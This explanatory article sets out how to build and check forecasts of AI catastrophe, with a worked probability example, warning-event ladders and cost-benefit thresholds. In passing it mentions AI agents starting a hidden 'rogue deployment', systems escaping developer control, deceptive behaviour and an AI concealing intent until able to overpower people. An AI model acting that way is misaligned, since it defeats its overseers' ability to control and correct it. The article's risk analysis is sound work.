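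Human misuse has a longer record. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, but the total doesn't show how much AI contributed. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk so far. That limit could soon be out of date. They model misuse by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. If 20 groups each make one attempt every two years and 1% of attempts succeed, there will be about one success a decade. If AI doubles the number of groups and triples their success rate, there will be about six a decade.

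On safeguards, METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so a conclusion from March is weak evidence about December. For society's wider defences, forecasters rely mainly on expert opinion. According to MIT Sloan, experts in the Delphi study gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only five when they assumed cost-effective mitigations, which nobody has tested against a real catastrophe.

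The last step has the least evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that researchers had described routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It adds that loss of control need not be catastrophic, and gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

### A complete example

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own. The first task is to define the forecast. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists five things that a conditional forecast has to fix: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population covered and the part that AI plays. Here they are:

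- The condition is that the United States and China do not both ban training runs larger than those of 2026 for six months or more. If they do, the forecast is void.
- The outcome is a disaster, or a linked series of disasters, that kills more than 10% of humanity.
- The deadline is 31 December 2030, and the deaths must happen by then.
- Deaths anywhere in the world count.
- The disaster would not have happened without an AI system's actions or help. Five judges, named in advance, decide this by majority.

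The relevant capability is AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental tasks. Base rates for human-level AI by the end of 2030 run from about 1% to 40%, and this forecaster starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence from 2026 is six times as likely in a world where the capability arrives by the end of 2030 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 6 to 9, which is 40%. The forecaster splits this into 15% by the end of 2028 and 25% in 2029 or 2030, because a system that arrives in November 2030 has only weeks to cause a disaster before the deadline.

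The table gives this middle forecast beside a sceptic's and a pessimist's. From deployment onwards, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Input | Sceptic | Middle | Range around the middle | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives by the end of 2030 | 10% | 40% | 20–65% | 85% |
| Part of that chance falling before the end of 2028 | 2% | 15% | 7.5–24% | 60% |
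| People deploy it with wide freedom to act | 80% | 90% | 75–98% | 95% |
| The system, or someone using it, makes a serious attempt at mass harm | 10% | 30% | 10–60% | 80% |
| Safeguards and human responses fail | 10% | 30% | 10–60% | 80% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies by the deadline, if the capability arrived by the end of 2028 | 3% | 30% | 3–60% | 80% |
| The same, if it arrived in 2029 or 2030 | 1% | 10% | 1–20% | 50% |
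| Weaker AI leads to the same disaster, if the capability doesn't arrive | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01–0.5% | 1% |
| Result | 0.01% | 0.6% | About 0.1–2% | 37% |

For the middle forecast, deployment, attempt and failed safeguards multiply to 8.1% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). Multiplying by the chance of reaching the stated scale gives a 2.43% chance of disaster if the capability arrives early and 0.81% if it arrives late. The total is therefore

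0.15 × 2.43% + 0.25 × 0.81% + 0.60 × 0.1% = 0.63%.

To find the input that matters most, the forecaster varies each one across its range while holding the others fixed. Varying the capability dates gives results from 0.36% to 0.96%. Varying the chance that the harm reaches the stated scale, which has the least evidence behind it, gives results from 0.12% to 1.2%, the widest range of any input.

The result would range from 0.01% if every input were at the low end of its range to 8% if every input were at the high end. If the errors in the inputs were independent, they would partly cancel, narrowing the range to roughly 0.1% to 2%. Some probably aren't independent, since difficult alignment would make both harmful attempts and failed safeguards more likely, so the true uncertainty is somewhat wider. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands over precise probabilities for rare or new events,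 and here "0.1% to 2%" conveys the uncertainty better than "0.63%".

### Where the sceptic and the pessimist part

The pessimist's forecast is about 3,700 times the sceptic's, but their different dates for AI progress explain little of the gap. If the sceptic adopts only the pessimist's dates, the sceptic's forecast rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the sceptic keeps the original dates and adopts all the pessimist's other inputs, it rises to 4.3%. Among the steps after deployment, they disagree most about scale, to which the sceptic assigns 3% and the pessimist 80%.

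About nine tenths of the sceptic's small total comes from weaker AI. Evidence that today's models help people build weapons would therefore change the sceptic's forecast more than another record on a mathematics benchmark would.

Real forecasters have disagreed in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that in 2023 sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried experts 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The two groups differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic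 in 2450.

### A ladder of smaller harms

Waiting until 2031 to score a forecast is too slow, but forecasters can also give probabilities for smaller events before then. AIRO already does this for AI-related incidents at several levels of severity. An incident reaches a level by causing enough deaths or equivalent damage, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

For each event, the forecaster should also state in advance how each possible answer would change the main forecast. The table shows these changes for the middle forecast of 0.6%, again with illustrative numbers.

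| Event and date | Chance | Main forecast if it happens | Main forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats top experts at nearly all mental tasks by the end of 2028 | 15% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| An AI system runs for a week outside its developer's control by the end of 2028 | 20% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by the end of 2029 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
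| AI causes 10,000 deaths in one event by the end of 2029 | 2% | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes a million deaths in one event by the end of 2029 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.6% |

The first row follows from the worked example, and the others are judgements. In every row, the two updated forecasts, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the original 0.6%, apart from rounding. A forecaster who breaks this rule already expects to change the forecast in a particular direction, and should change it now. The rows overlap, so three quiet results don't justify lowering the forecast by the full amount three times.

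Smaller events can provide evidence about which camp is right sooner than the catastrophe can. Suppose the sceptic gives the 50-death event a 5% chance and the pessimist gives it 60%. If it happens, the evidence favours the pessimist by 12 to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by 2.4 to one, which is more than the 1.6 to one from reaching 2031 without a catastrophe.

McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters for updates of this kind. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Sceptical superforecasters gave this a 16% chance on average. If it happened, they would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by an average of 13, though one person's hundredfold increase accounts for nearly all of that. The concerned experts gave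 it a 37% chance on average and would multiply their estimates by an average of 1.9. Only eight superforecasters and five experts answered, so one person's answer can change these averages a lot.

They also asked whether developers or experts would conclude, after a costly incident, that a leading company's AI system had behaved deceptively. The concerned experts gave this a 66% chance by 2030, but if it happened they would raise their estimates of the danger by only a tenth, because they already expect it. The superforecasters gave it 32% and would roughly triple their estimates. A useful ladder therefore needs some events that would surprise each side.

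Some indicators of danger can be checked without a disaster happening. The median expert in LEAP's ninth wave expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Readers can use the FBI's figures to check whether harm is growing along with capability. But these losses are far less severe than mass death, so they should change a forecast of catastrophe only slightly.

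AIRO uses AI models to make conditional forecasts of this kind. The models predict the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then forecast the risks assuming the score turns out higher or lower. On 10 September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own range, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise AIRO's headline forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%. In March, anyone can look up the score and check whether the forecasts moved about as much as the models predicted.

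As with forecasts conditional on a slowdown, that factor doesn't measure cause and effect. A high capability score might come from a reckless race between companies, which would be dangerous for other reasons too.

### Promising to reconsider in 2028

People who warn about AI have occasionally tried to set a date for changing their minds. *Consider chilling out in 2028* was posted in mid-2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk for about two decades. It proposed that the whole community pause and rethink its focus on doom if January 2028 still felt "basically like it does today". The author called this a collective "stop loss order", after the standing instruction to sell a share once its price falls to a set level.

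The author accepted that AI posed a real problem but suspected some of the alarm came from people's emotional needs. If so, the danger would always seem to be growing and always be a few years away. The author admitted having no precise definition of "basically like it does today", and also anticipated the excuse that people had prevented the disaster by heeding the warning.

Most critics in the comments under *Consider chilling out in 2028* objected to the date. One wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so about 80% of recorded predictions wouldn't be proven wrong by an uneventful 2028. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power should slow substantially around 2030 if AI hasn't transformed the economy by then. A third thought the advice was backwards, and that people should relax now and work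 hardest as the danger gets near. Someone also pointed out that preventing a dangerous technology is no less important if it arrives late.

The objection to the date is weaker now, at least for people who accept the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If nothing like that exists in January 2028, they should change their timelines. Life going on as normal that month would be much weaker evidence about the danger itself, because people worried about the danger may expect that too. Jurkovic, for example, gave at least an 80% chance that people will be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027.

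A better promise to update specifies a measurable event and how much the forecast would change. The pessimist in the worked example could promise to lower their forecast from 37% to 19% if AI doesn't beat top experts at nearly all mental tasks by the end of 2028, and to raise it to 49% if it does. Sceptics should make similar promises, but the sceptic in the example would barely change their forecast after either result, so they need to name a different event, perhaps a serious attempt by an AI system to escape control.

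### Disasters that give no warning

Ladders could fail to give warning if an AI system capable of overpowering humanity behaved well until it was ready to act, because nobody would see the smaller harms first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that work on such sudden loss of control usually focuses more on preventing superintelligence or aligning it than on building detailed scenarios and risk models.

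A forecaster can allow for the gap by stating how much of the risk would come without warning. If half of the 0.6% is risk of that kind, the forecast can't fall below about 0.3%, even if none of the events on the ladder happen. Tests of capability and concealment become more important in that case, because they can reveal danger before anyone is hurt.

Someone who objects that a catastrophe would come without warning also can't treat every accident as confirmation. If a quiet year doesn't lower their probability of catastrophe at all, a small disaster can't raise it, because the two updated forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome was, have to average to the original.

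Smaller disasters might also make the large one less likely by frightening governments into action. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that this won't happen automatically. In its model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, a catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so fear of one doesn't change who gains by moving first. A small disaster can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The argument assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, but governments could change that, for example by making developers liable for harm.

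McCaslin and colleagues handled the problem by including the world's response in the question. They asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and a panel of experts would then find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. The superforecasters gave this only a 6% chance, but if it happened, they would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 23 on average.

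### Acting on an uncertain probability

People who disagree about the exact risk can still agree on what to do. As with the flood wall in the earlier example, a measure is worth its cost when the risk is higher than

cost / (loss × share of the risk that the measure removes).

Suppose 800 million deaths count as a loss of $800 trillion, or $1 million each, and an international testing programme would cost $800 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is then worth paying for if the risk is above 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 37% should both support it, without needing to settle their disagreement. If a programme removed the same share of the risk for $8 billion, it would be worth paying for at any risk above 0.01%.

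The middle forecaster has a harder decision because the range of 0.1% to 2% includes the 1% threshold. This forecaster should look for a cheaper measure or better evidence about the scale of harm, since the scale of harm affects the result most.

This reasoning fails when a measure is very expensive, because the exact probability then matters again. If ending AI development would remove half the risk but cost $80 trillion in lost growth, it would be worthwhile only above 20%, so the people at 2% and 37% would disagree about it. The share of the risk removed is also a guess, and it could be negative, for example if a law held back careful developers and let careless ones take the lead. Abaluck makes the related point that conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which.

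Like Gowers's calculation about mathematicians, this reasoning can justify too many projects, and no government can spend $800 billion on each of a hundred imagined dangers. Airline regulators avoid this problem because they can count failures. In the United States, as Murray and colleagues note, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Anyone who claims that the risk from AI is above 1% should at least show the steps that lead to that figure and the evidence for each one.

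### A checklist for a new forecast

1. Find the original wording, and write down the event, including how many people it affects.
2. Write down the deadline. Check whether "by 2030" includes that year.
3. Note any condition, and who will decide whether it was met.
4. Check what part AI must play for the event to count.
5. Decide whether the number is about capability or harm. If it is about capability, stop treating it as a probability of disaster.
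6. Ask how the forecaster produced the number and what would make them halve it.
7. Look up the forecaster's record, and note which kinds of question it covers.
8. Choose a reference class before working out the base rate, then try a second class that a critic would prefer.
9. Fill in the steps from capability to harm with your own numbers and a range for each.
10. Find the input that moves the result most, and look for evidence about that one first.
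11. List events that should happen before the deadline if the forecast is right. Give each a date, a probability and the update that would follow from either answer.
12. Estimate how much of the risk could arrive without warning.
13. Work out which decision depends on the number, and the probability at which that decision would change.
14. Write down your own forecast with today's date, and keep it where somebody else can find it in January 2031.
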